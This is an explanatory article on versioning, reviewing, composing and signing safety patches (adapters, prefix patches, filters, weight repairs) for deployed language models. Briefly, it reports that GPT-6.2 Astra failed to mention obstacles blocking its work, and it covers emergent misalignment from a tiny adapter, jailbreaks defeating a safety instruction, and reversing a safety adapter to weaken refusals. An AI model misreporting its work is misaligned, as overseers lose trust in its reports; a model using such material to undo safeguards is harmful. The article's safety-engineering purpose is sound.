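# Version control and change review for safety patches to deployed language models

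## What a safety patch is and what it changes in a deployed model

A safety patch is a small change that a provider makes to a deployed language model, or to the software around it, to fix one unsafe behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging a user's delusions. Version control means keeping an identified copy of each version of a product and a record of what changed between them. Change review means checking a change before users receive it. Software teams have long done both, and providers of language models need to do the same because they alter their models between major releases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the public log for ChatGPT, list changes to its everyday model in January, February, March and May 2026.

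In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) compare fixing safety faults in language models to patching software. They argue that a known fault should not have to wait for the next major version, since major versions typically arrive once or twice a year. They propose a prefix patch, a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the user's input, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

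### What produces an answer

A language model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses the model's weights, usually billions of numbers arranged in large tables called matrices.

Developers set the weights in two stages. Pre-training adjusts them until the model predicts ordinary text well. Post-training then adjusts them towards the behaviour the developer wants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own post-training method. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include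 correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts affects the model's behaviour. The base model of a patch is the fixed set of weights the patch applies to. For a deployed chat model, those weights have already been through post-training.

Users always interact with more than a model's weights. The model receives the operator's text instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt. Providers can also add other text. In a later safety update, OpenAI gave the model "safety summaries" as context for sensitive conversations and found that everyday answers were broadly comparable with and without them. Filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that check inputs or outputs and can block them. Since June 2026, developers who use OpenAI's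 models have been able to request moderation scores for the input and output along with each response, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

The serving stack is everything that turns weights into answers, including prompts, filters, routing, sampling settings, compilers and hardware. Routing can change which model replies. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system may switch models from one message to the next when a chat turns to a sensitive subject (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Changes to settings can also affect answers. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 on two settings and accidentally shortened it on another, then reversed the accidental change on 4 February. In September 2026 it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the image understanding of two GPT-6 models, and advised developers who send images to rerun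 their evaluations.

These changes make it harder to tell which version of a model a person is using. A snapshot is a dated model version that is meant not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" moved to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026, so developers who used that name got a different model without editing anything. A name's format does not reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that, among its Claude models, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a snapshot's ID constant, but its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It says these infrastructure updates are the most likely cause when a stable ID starts to behave differently. Someone investigating an unsafe answer therefore has to find out which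 part of the system produced it before deciding what to patch.

### How an adapter changes the weights

When the fault does lie in the weights, the provider can retrain all of them or train a small addition. The common form of addition is the adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced under the name low-rank adaptation. They freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

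W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, the rank, to be small. B starts as all zeros, so the patched model is identical to the original until training changes B. A constant multiplier on BA sets the strength of the addition.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original count. The reduction can be far larger for a whole model, because developers need not adapt every matrix. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A provider can store the adapter separately from the base model, or merge it by computing W + BA in advance so that the model runs as fast as before. Subtracting BA from the merged matrix recovers the original.

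Such a small change does not necessarily have a small effect. BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so 131,072 trained numbers can shift all 16.8 million entries of W at once. Every request then passes through the altered matrix, so an adapter trained on dosage questions is also used to compute answers about tax law.

The number of parameters an update changes does not predict the size of its effect, which can be large or close to nothing. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers (26 bytes) on top of a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. That gain depended on the training method and the test set-up. It came from reinforcement learning, and supervised training on worked answers reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Elsewhere in the paper,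 the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K under a different set-up, which leaves much less to gain. The effect also does not appear in every model family. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), adapters of the same type with four or fewer trained parameters changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

The bigger concern for safety work is an effect that spreads beyond its target. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply. Training on safe financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment within about 40 examples and prevent its return, but the safe answers in the training data were much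 longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, further bad training could misalign the model again. Misalignment did spread in their experiments, but the results were sensitive to superficial features of the data. Because they used deliberately harmful advice, which a safety patch would not, the finding is evidence of how broadly a tiny adapter can affect a model's behaviour, but offers little evidence of how often a well-meant one goes wrong.

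### A real safety update: GPT-5 in October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. The update covered signs of psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff defined the harms, measured them, checked their definitions with outside experts, retrained the model and changed the product around it, then measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's.

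OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of the model. The safety test score is the share of answers in which a grading model found nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. SimpleQA is a set of about 4,000 short factual questions.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
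| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

On the mental health test, failures fell from about 73% of answers to about 7%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so these rates don't represent ordinary use, and the comparison probably overstates the improvement. In real traffic, OpenAI estimates a smaller but still large improvement, with 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% fewer in conversations where emotional reliance was the issue. Any estimate from live traffic is uncertain because such conversations are rare. About 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

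In the bottom rows of the table, the extremism score fell by less than a point, which may be due to chance. The three-point rise in hallucinations is less likely to be, since with 4,000 questions chance would typically shift the difference by only about one point. OpenAI does not say whether the safety training caused the rise.

OpenAI changed other parts of the system around the same time as the weights. Its router had been sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, and with the October update it began sending them to the retrained GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks around that time. A user who noticed a difference could not have told which change caused it. OpenAI also does not say how much the weights changed, so the update is the closest public case to a small safety patch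 but not a clear example of one.

Its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost some of that improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, reports that scores fell from 0.944 for the October version to 0.883 on mental health, and from 0.986 to 0.945 on emotional reliance. Early measurements on live users suggested a slight improvement on mental health, with low statistical confidence. The same document gives the August version 0.688 on emotional reliance, where the earlier addendum gave it 0.507. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. Scores like these are hard to interpret without a record of the test version used.

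### The software cycle, and where models depart from it

Changes to ordinary software follow a settled routine. A programmer proposes a change and records the reason for it. The version-control system stores the exact lines that differ from the previous version, known as the diff. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the diff and approves it. The team then releases the new version, monitors it, and restores the old one if something breaks.

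Model providers already follow much of this process. OpenAI describes automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety checks that can block a launch, and a trial with a small number of users. It has also had to roll back an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please.

Reviewers have to learn what a change to weights does by running the model and looking at its answers, because they cannot read the change the way they would read a change to code. If a programmer lowers the maximum daily dose in a pharmacy program, the diff is one line, and a colleague can see which number changed and trace where the program uses it. The diff for one adapted matrix is a grid of 16.8 million small decimal numbers, none of which stands for a medicine or a dose.

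Those answers also vary from one run to the next. Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws each token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls this, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest token. Some models, including GPT-6 Astra according to OpenAI, don't accept a custom temperature.

Temperature zero does not remove the variation either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can alter its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size affects the order of the sums. When two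 candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. tianpan.co's *Temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) reports that in the company's experiment, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different answers.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that the swaps are rare. In a half-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, moving from single requests to batches of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them near-ties. But a long answer has many steps, and one swap is enough to make it differ. In their tests on GSM8K with small models, 53.8% of answers differed at some point between the two conditions. Special training reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Server software can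 remove the effect entirely by fixing the order of the sums, though they estimate that this roughly halves the speed.

A tester learns very little about a patch from seeing the old and patched models answer one question differently. It is more useful to compare how often each model gives unsafe answers across many questions and repeated runs.

### An invented example: the medication-dose patch

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to make the later steps easier to follow. A company runs a chat model with 8 billion weights, using a snapshot dated 1 September 2026. Its staff discover that when users ask how much of a medicine to take, the model sometimes recommends too high a dose, most often for children and people who take several medicines. On a test set of 500 such questions, 60 answers (12%) are unsafe.

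The team trains a rank-16 adapter on answers that pharmacists have corrected. The adapter modifies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, or 64 matrices in total. It adds 8,388,608 parameters, equal to about 0.1% of the model's weight count, and its file is about 17 megabytes. The system prompt, filters and router stay the same. The patched model has to stop recommending unsafe doses and still help a parent who asks what "twice daily" means on a label. The patched model gets its own snapshot name, but for now the company's public alias still points to the September version.

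## Choosing the form of the patch

Once a provider knows which part of the system produces an unsafe answer, it has to decide where to put the fix. It can add a line to the system prompt, place a filter before or after the model, attach a prefix patch or a separate adapter, or change the weights permanently. It can make a permanent change by merging an adapter or by training the weights further.

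| Form | Time to make | How deep it reaches | Cost at run time | How it comes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt line | Minutes | Works only as far as the model follows it | A few extra tokens per request | Delete the line |
| Filter | Minutes for a simple rule, longer for a trained classifier | Inputs and outputs only | An extra check per request, often by a second model | Switch it off |
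| Prefix patch | 1.7 hours in one test | Influences every layer but leaves the weights alone | 2.5% in the same test | Stop attaching it |
| Separate adapter | 2.3 hours in the same test | Changes the calculation at every adapted matrix | 24% in the same test | Unload it |
| Merged or edited weights | Minutes to hours of training | Changes the weights themselves | None | Restore a saved copy, or subtract the exact adapter |

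Arif and colleagues measured the times and percentages in the table on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The other entries follow from how each form works.

A system prompt line or a simple filter rule is also easier to review, because anyone can read it before it goes live. Reviewers can judge the other three forms of patch only by testing the model.

### Instructions and filters

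In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. In November 2026, OpenAI added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, to reduce these omissions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the instructions reduce them substantially.

The Codex instructions do not change the weights, so the tendency remains in the model. OpenAI also sells access to GPT-6.2 Astra through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own products. A developer who writes a different system prompt does not get the Codex instructions. This kind of patch protects only the users of one product, and the provider has to repeat it everywhere else the model runs.

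How well an instruction works also depends on the model and on the user. Arif and colleagues tried a short, generic safety instruction on three open models that they had first trained to be overly compliant. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer fell from 68% to 28% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 70% to 57% for Mistral-7B. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, all succeeded with or without the instruction. This is a weak test of what a provider could achieve, since a real patch would name the fault and describe the right behaviour.

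A filter can work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. In the medication-dose example, a filter could block any answer that recommends more than the maximum daily amount of a common painkiller. But it could not easily determine whether a dose suits a particular child, and when it blocks an answer, the parent still doesn't know how much to give. If the rule is too broad, the filter also blocks harmless questions. Filters are easy to version because a provider can give each release a fixed name and leave that release unchanged.

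### How policy patching works

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Arif and colleagues' prefix patch, which they call a policy patch, adds 50 vectors before those of the user's text. These 50 vectors contain 204,800 trained numbers, about 0.003% of the model's size.

The model processes the prefix like 50 more tokens of input, so it should take about as much compute as a system prompt line of the same length. But the vectors do not have to match any real words, so training can set them to values that no written instruction would produce. Only someone who runs the model can attach them, because ordinary chat interfaces do not accept vectors.

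Training requires a safer reference model to copy. The researchers need only its answers, so it can be from another model family or available only through an API. Before training, they fill the 50 positions with the vectors of a short instruction to be helpful and generate safe responses. With that start, 82% of toxicity test prompts produced no toxic answer after training, compared with 34% when the vectors started as random numbers.

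The first stage of training is supervised imitation. The reference model answers each training prompt, and training adjusts the prefix until the patched model gives those answers a high probability. Imitation alone produces fluent text but leaves toxicity close to its original level.

The second stage teaches the prefix to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. For each prompt, the researchers pair an answer from the reference model, y₁, with an answer from the unpatched model, y₂. An automated scorer rates the toxicity of both from 0 to 1. They keep the pair only if y₁ scores no more than 0.5 and the two scores differ by more than 0.3, so that the prefix doesn't learn from pairs in which both answers are bad. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs:

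r = log[p₊(y₁) / p(y₁)] − log[p₊(y₂) / p(y₂)]

loss = −log σ(βr)

Here p is the probability that the unpatched model gives a particular answer, and p₊ is the probability with the patch attached. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the main experiments. If the patch changes nothing, r is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If the patch doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the toxic one, r rises to about 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. Training repeatedly adjusts the prefix to lower the loss.

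Preference training can't replace imitation. Without the imitation stage, toxicity fell but the text became much less fluent. Training a patch with both stages took 1,079 examples and produced a 4.7-megabyte file, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model. A provider could send the patch file to customers who run the model on their own machines.

### Prefix or adapter?

Arif and colleagues compared two forms of patch, an adapter and a prefix, on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They sampled several answers to each prompt, took the highest toxicity score, and averaged those scores over all prompts. A rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters cut the average by 73%, to 0.21. The prefix, with 0.2 million parameters, cut it by 69%, to 0.24. A rank-1 adapter did exactly as well as the prefix.

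The adapter had lower toxicity at every amount of training data tested, but its lead was smaller than the effect of changing the prefix's settings. Doubling the prefix to 100 vectors lowered the toxicity score to about 0.14. Raising β to 0.3 lowered it to about 0.12, with some loss of fluency. The comparison shows that a prefix can compete with an adapter on this task, but it gives little evidence about which would do better if researchers tuned both with equal care.

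The difference in runtime overhead is much clearer. The prefix added 2.5% and the rank-16 adapter added 24%. Reducing the adapter to rank 1 still added 22.5%, which suggests that most of the overhead comes from doing an extra calculation at every adapted matrix, however small that calculation is.

Merging the adapter removes this overhead, but the provider then has no separate file to unload, and a server can no longer apply the patch to some requests and not others. To undo the change, the provider needs either a saved copy of the original weights or the exact adapter to subtract. On the figures above, keeping the adapter separate makes the patch easy to remove but adds up to a quarter in run-time overhead. A provider's own overhead could be quite different, because it depends on the serving software and on how many matrices the adapter changes.

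A patch can weaken a model's other abilities even if it leaves the weights unchanged. With the toxicity prefix attached, Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 45.7% to 45.1%, and Llama-3-8B's barely changed. The score of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. Aya also had the largest safety gain, with the share of prompts that produced a toxic answer falling from 88% to under 2%.

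The patched models gave no unsafe answers to harmful requests or jailbreaks. In the harmful-request test, the patched model and its reference model also had identical fluency scores to four decimal places in all three model families, most likely because both gave the same stock refusals. Arif and colleagues do not report how these models respond to harmless requests, so the results don't rule out that the prefix made the models refuse everything.

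### Combining patches

A deployed model will probably need more than one patch. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix on Llama-2-7B to reduce toxicity and another to reduce gender bias, then tried several ways of getting both effects at once.

- **Averaging** takes the two finished prefixes and averages their numbers.
- **Stacking** freezes the toxicity prefix, trains a second prefix with the first one in place, and uses both together.
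- **Sequential training** takes the toxicity prefix and continues training it on the bias task.

Replay means mixing toxicity examples into the later training, so that the patch keeps practising what it learned first.

| Patch | Prompts with a toxic answer | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the two | 100% | 60% |
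| Stacked, with replay | 83% | 15% |
| Sequential, with replay | 58% | 3% |
| Sequential, without replay | 58% | 9% |

Averaging eliminated the toxicity patch's effect. Sequential training did best, but it lost part of the original gain. Replay did not protect that gain, since the toxic rate was 58% with or without it. Replay improved the bias result, however, and kept answers to the toxicity prompts much more fluent.

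Stacking is the most instructive failure. The toxic rate rose from 43% to 83% even though the toxicity prefix was frozen and so was unchanged in the final test. A provider could confirm that a patch file was intact and correctly attached, and still have lost most of the patch's benefit.

The problem worsened with a third patch, which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The toxic rate reached 85% with sequential training and 93% with stacking, although both versions refused harmful requests well. Averaging all three prefixes left the model slightly less safe on harmful requests than with no patch. The researchers always trained the toxicity patch first, so their results can't show whether the oldest patch degrades most or whether toxicity patches are unusually fragile. A provider would need to train the same patches in a different order to find out.

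Comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with other results, because the absolute rates vary between tests. Elsewhere in the same paper, the toxicity patch alone leaves Llama-2-7B with a toxic rate of 12.5% in one test and 18.3% in another, well below the 43% here.

Stacking, which joins two prefixes end to end, lost most of the toxicity improvement when Arif and colleagues tested it. It was the closest thing to concatenation that they tested, so their results do not support their conclusion that "simple concatenation composes specialists into multi-risk patches".

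Merging model patches is very different from merging code. When two programmers edit different lines of a file, version-control software keeps both edits exactly as written, and if they edit the same line it reports a conflict. Two good edits can still interact badly, but a programmer can usually trace why. Two model patches both influence every answer, and no software warns that they conflict. This is also true of adapters: adding two of them to a matrix gives the same weights in either order, but their combined effect on the model's behaviour is not the sum of their separate effects. A provider should therefore treat each combination of patches as a new version and repeat the tests for every earlier patch.

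### Repairing the weights directly

Three methods published in 2026 change the weights to try to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Many companies fine-tune a chat model, meaning that they train it further on their own data, and even harmless data can have this effect. The methods also try to preserve what the model learned from the new data.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired models by training them on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the model declines. The repair took a minute or two. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions and answers, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful test requests, and after the repair it complied with none. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below their rates before the harmful fine-tuning. Performance on ordinary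 tasks hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training on a single refusal works because different refusals change the model's weights in similar ways. Each training example has a gradient, which determines how training on it changes the weights. They compared the main directions of a single refusal's gradient with those of the average gradient over 256 refusals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. General refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94, so training on one changes the model in much the same way as training on the whole set. The choice of example still matters. Llama-2-7B complied with 16.4% of harmful requests after training on a refusal about malware, but with none after training on one of the best general refusals.

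Another study only partly reproduced this result. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested the single-example repair against their own method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it worked perfectly after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. After 500 examples from a different dataset, only 67% of answers to harmful requests were safe, and after 1,000 from a third, only 13%. Zhang and colleagues had reported full recovery after as many as 1,000 harmful examples. The two teams used different data and safety tests, and either could explain the gap. A provider should not assume that one example will be enough for its own model.

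TRACE takes much longer to prepare but is quicker to apply. It trains one adapter that a provider can add to many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, by alternating between two steps:

1. Switch the adapter off and train the model briefly on harmful and ordinary examples, so that its safety gets slightly worse.
2. Freeze the model, switch the adapter on, and train the adapter to restore refusals while still doing ordinary tasks well.

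The adapter is therefore trained on a model that gets steadily worse, and it has to work at every stage of the decline. Preparing the adapter took about 21 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, and merging it into a customer's model took 0.41 seconds. In tests where users had trained only on harmful data, every answer to a harmful request was safe. Where they had mixed harmful data with a real task, at least 94% of those answers were safe, and accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model.

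The most useful result for version control came from removing parts of the method. When Li and colleagues trained the adapter only on the original base model and then added it to a damaged one, just 16% of answers were safe, compared with about 10% with no repair. Training the adapter along the full path of decline raised this to 100%. So a patch that works on the weights it was trained with may do almost nothing on a slightly different version. Leaving out the ordinary examples was even worse, because the patched model repeated the same few tokens whatever the question.

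TRACE has its own gaps. Li and colleagues tested it on two models, with about 8 and 9 billion weights, and trained the adapter to give one fixed refusal sentence. They leave borderline requests, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, to future work. They also did not test the patch against users who submit many fine-tuning jobs to find one that defeats it.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, avoid training altogether. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model, record its internal activity, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, that roughly separates the two kinds of prompt. They then compute a rank-1 adapter from it:

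ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The term vᵀW picks out the part of a matrix's output that lies along v, and λ sets how much to strengthen it. Setting λ to 0.2 makes that part 20% stronger in the original model and leaves everything else the same. For models with 1 to 2 billion weights, finding the directions takes a minute or two on one older graphics processor. An operator can load the adapter onto any fine-tuned version of the same base model and later unload it.

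Han and Takahashi tested it on fine-tuned models that other people had published, which is closer to real use than damaging a model on purpose. The table gives the average change in points on scales from 0 to 100, where higher is always better.

| Base model (fine-tuned versions) | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
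| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The gains are modest, and three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B versions got worse overall despite the average improvement. The scores are also noisy. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. Relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The benefit on the smallest Llama models is fairly large, but changes of a point or two mean little.

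The researchers' choice of harmless prompts caused part of the side effect. For one Llama version, switching to a general set of instructions turned an average loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. Han and Takahashi also warn that anyone who obtains such an adapter could reverse its sign and weaken a model's refusals, so a provider needs to control who can copy the file.

### What tests on small models leave open

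Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. The main exception is GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, which Zhang and colleagues repaired through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service required at least ten examples. The repair reduced unsafe responses from 12.4% to zero, so a brief repair can work on a large commercial model, at least when the damage is mild.

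How side effects change with model size is less clear. In Han and Takahashi's tests, the larger models lost more of their willingness to accept harmless requests, but the researchers had also doubled λ for those models, so the stronger patch may be responsible. None of the four papers tests a current frontier model, or one that works through a long task with tools, where a patch has to keep working over thousands of tokens.

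The kind of fault also matters. These experiments mostly start with models that fail on most test prompts, and they succeed by making the model refuse or avoid a whole class of content. A single refusal example can restore that behaviour because the model has already learned it. The medication-dose patch has to correct answers that are wrong 12% of the time. Refusal examples don't contain the right dose for a child, so the team in the invented example trained its adapter on answers corrected by pharmacists.

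On the day it finds the fault, that team could add a system prompt line telling the model to ask for a child's age and weight before discussing a dose, as a stopgap while the adapter is trained. When the adapter is ready, the team keeps it separate for the trial period, accepts the extra running cost, and decides later whether to merge it. The team also tests the adapter with and without the temporary line, because the two together are a different version from either alone.

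## Recording each version so that it can be rebuilt and traced

The medication-dose team has a base model, an adapter and a temporary line in the system prompt, which it can combine in several ways. If a user reports an unsafe dose six months from now, the team will need to know which combination produced the answer and be able to run it again. It may also have to retrain the adapter when the company replaces the base model. The team can use a version name for these tasks only if the name points to a complete record.

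### What a version has to pin down

To run a version again, the team needs everything that affected its answers: the base weights, the adapter, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the system prompt, the filters, the sampling settings, the software that runs the model, and the type of hardware. To rebuild the adapter, it also needs the training data, the training code and the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

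Small items on this list can make a large difference. A tokenizer usually comes with a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the messages into the exact text that the model receives. The template for Llama-3.2 inserts a date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that when their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different answers on different graphics processors (GPUs) because the date had changed. The answers would otherwise have matched, and the researchers could easily have blamed the hardware for the difference.

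Hardware can change a model's output on its own. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a model always chose its most likely token, but its accuracy on a mathematics competition still varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. That is only about three of the competition's 30 problems, but the length of the answers also varied by up to 9,000 tokens. The results differed because different GPUs add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding.

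Some inference software chooses that order by timing several options and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three types of GPU, and it picked the same option on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one machine changed one of the nine choices. Recording the software's version number is therefore not enough unless the team also saves the chosen options or turns the search off. Cooper and colleagues' software fixes the order in advance, and its matrix multiplications matched to the last bit on all three GPU types, but it does not yet cover the rest of the calculation.

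Training involves the same rounding, and each step builds on the one before, so the same code, data and seed can produce a slightly different adapter on another machine. The team should keep the adapter file itself and use the training record to investigate faults or make a replacement.

### A registry entry for the medication-dose patch

A model registry is a database that records each model version's origin, test results and release status. The entry below is for the invented patch, and all its values are invented. The hashes, which the next part explains, are shortened.

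| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | chat-8b-2026-09-01-dose-1 |
| Root hash | 91d4…c07e |
| Parent | chat-8b-2026-09-01, hash 7c1e…a94d |
| Patch | Rank-16 adapter on 64 matrices, kept separate, strength 1.0, 17 MB, hash e02b…51f7 |
| Purpose | Stop unsafe medication-dose advice |
| Training data | dose-answers, version 3: 2,400 answers with pharmacists' corrections, hash 5a60…8be2 |
| Training code | Revision 4be81d, seed 20260914 |
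| Tokenizer and chat template | Version 5, no date inserted |
| System prompt | Version 41, without the temporary dosage line |
| Filters and router | Input filter 12, output filter 9, router 17 |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, at most 1,500 tokens |
| Inference software | Version 2.8.1, automatic tuning off |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU per copy, batches of up to 32 |
| Tests | Links to results, each with the version of the test |
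| Change record | CR-0387 |
| Status | In testing; the public alias still points to the parent |

The adapter combined with the temporary line gets its own entry, which differs in the system prompt row and the root hash. Each row names a fixed version, because an alias could later point to something else. The test row includes each test's version for the same reason. The patch approvers' names belong in the change record.

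### Hashes and the manifest

A content hash is a short value that software computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a very different one. The function's design makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same hash. A file name doesn't offer this protection, because anyone with access can replace the file and keep the name.

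Hashing only the weights would miss changes to the configuration file, which usually holds the multiplier that sets an adapter's strength. If someone changed the multiplier from 1 to 0, the patch would do nothing, yet the base weights and the adapter would still match their hashes. Hashing every file separately would catch that change, but it wouldn't catch a wrong combination of approved files. If someone combined the new adapter with last month's configuration file, each file would still match a hash that the team had once approved.

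For this reason, CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one manifest for the whole model. A manifest lists every file with its hash. Software puts the list into a standard format and then hashes the list itself:

root hash = H(name₁, H(file₁), name₂, H(file₂), …)

Here H is the hash function. A change to any file changes that file's hash and therefore the root hash, so one short value can identify the complete version in the registry, test reports and server logs. Someone who downloads only some of the files can still check them against the list.

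The system prompt, filter settings and sampling settings are short text, so the team can save them as files and include them too. The team can also include a file that names the intended hardware, but the hash of that file can't show which machine ran a request, so the servers have to log that separately.

Exact hashes also pick up differences that hardly matter. Two machines that merge the same adapter into the same weights may round a few numbers differently and produce different hashes. Subtracting an adapter from merged weights recovers the original weights only up to rounding error, so the result will usually fail a hash check against the September snapshot. A team that may need the exact original has to keep a copy of it.

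### What a signature proves

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature guards against this by tying the manifest to an identity. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard for this, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS, in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. The file contains the list of hashes and one signature that covers the whole list. Signers can use their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a service based on short-lived certificates that leaves them no long-term key to protect. A user checks a model in three steps:

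1. Confirm that the signature is valid and comes from a trusted identity.
2. Compute the hash of each file again.
3. Compare the results with the signed list, and reject the model if any differ.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular identity signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the model is safe, accurate or fair, as CoSAI points out. The medication-dose team could validly sign a patch that makes the model give lethal advice. Signatures are also little help to users of a hosted chatbot, who never receive the files to check.

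A signature also can't reveal tampering that happened before signing. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training then resumed from the damaged copy, and a signature on the finished model would still have been valid. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, and again at publication.

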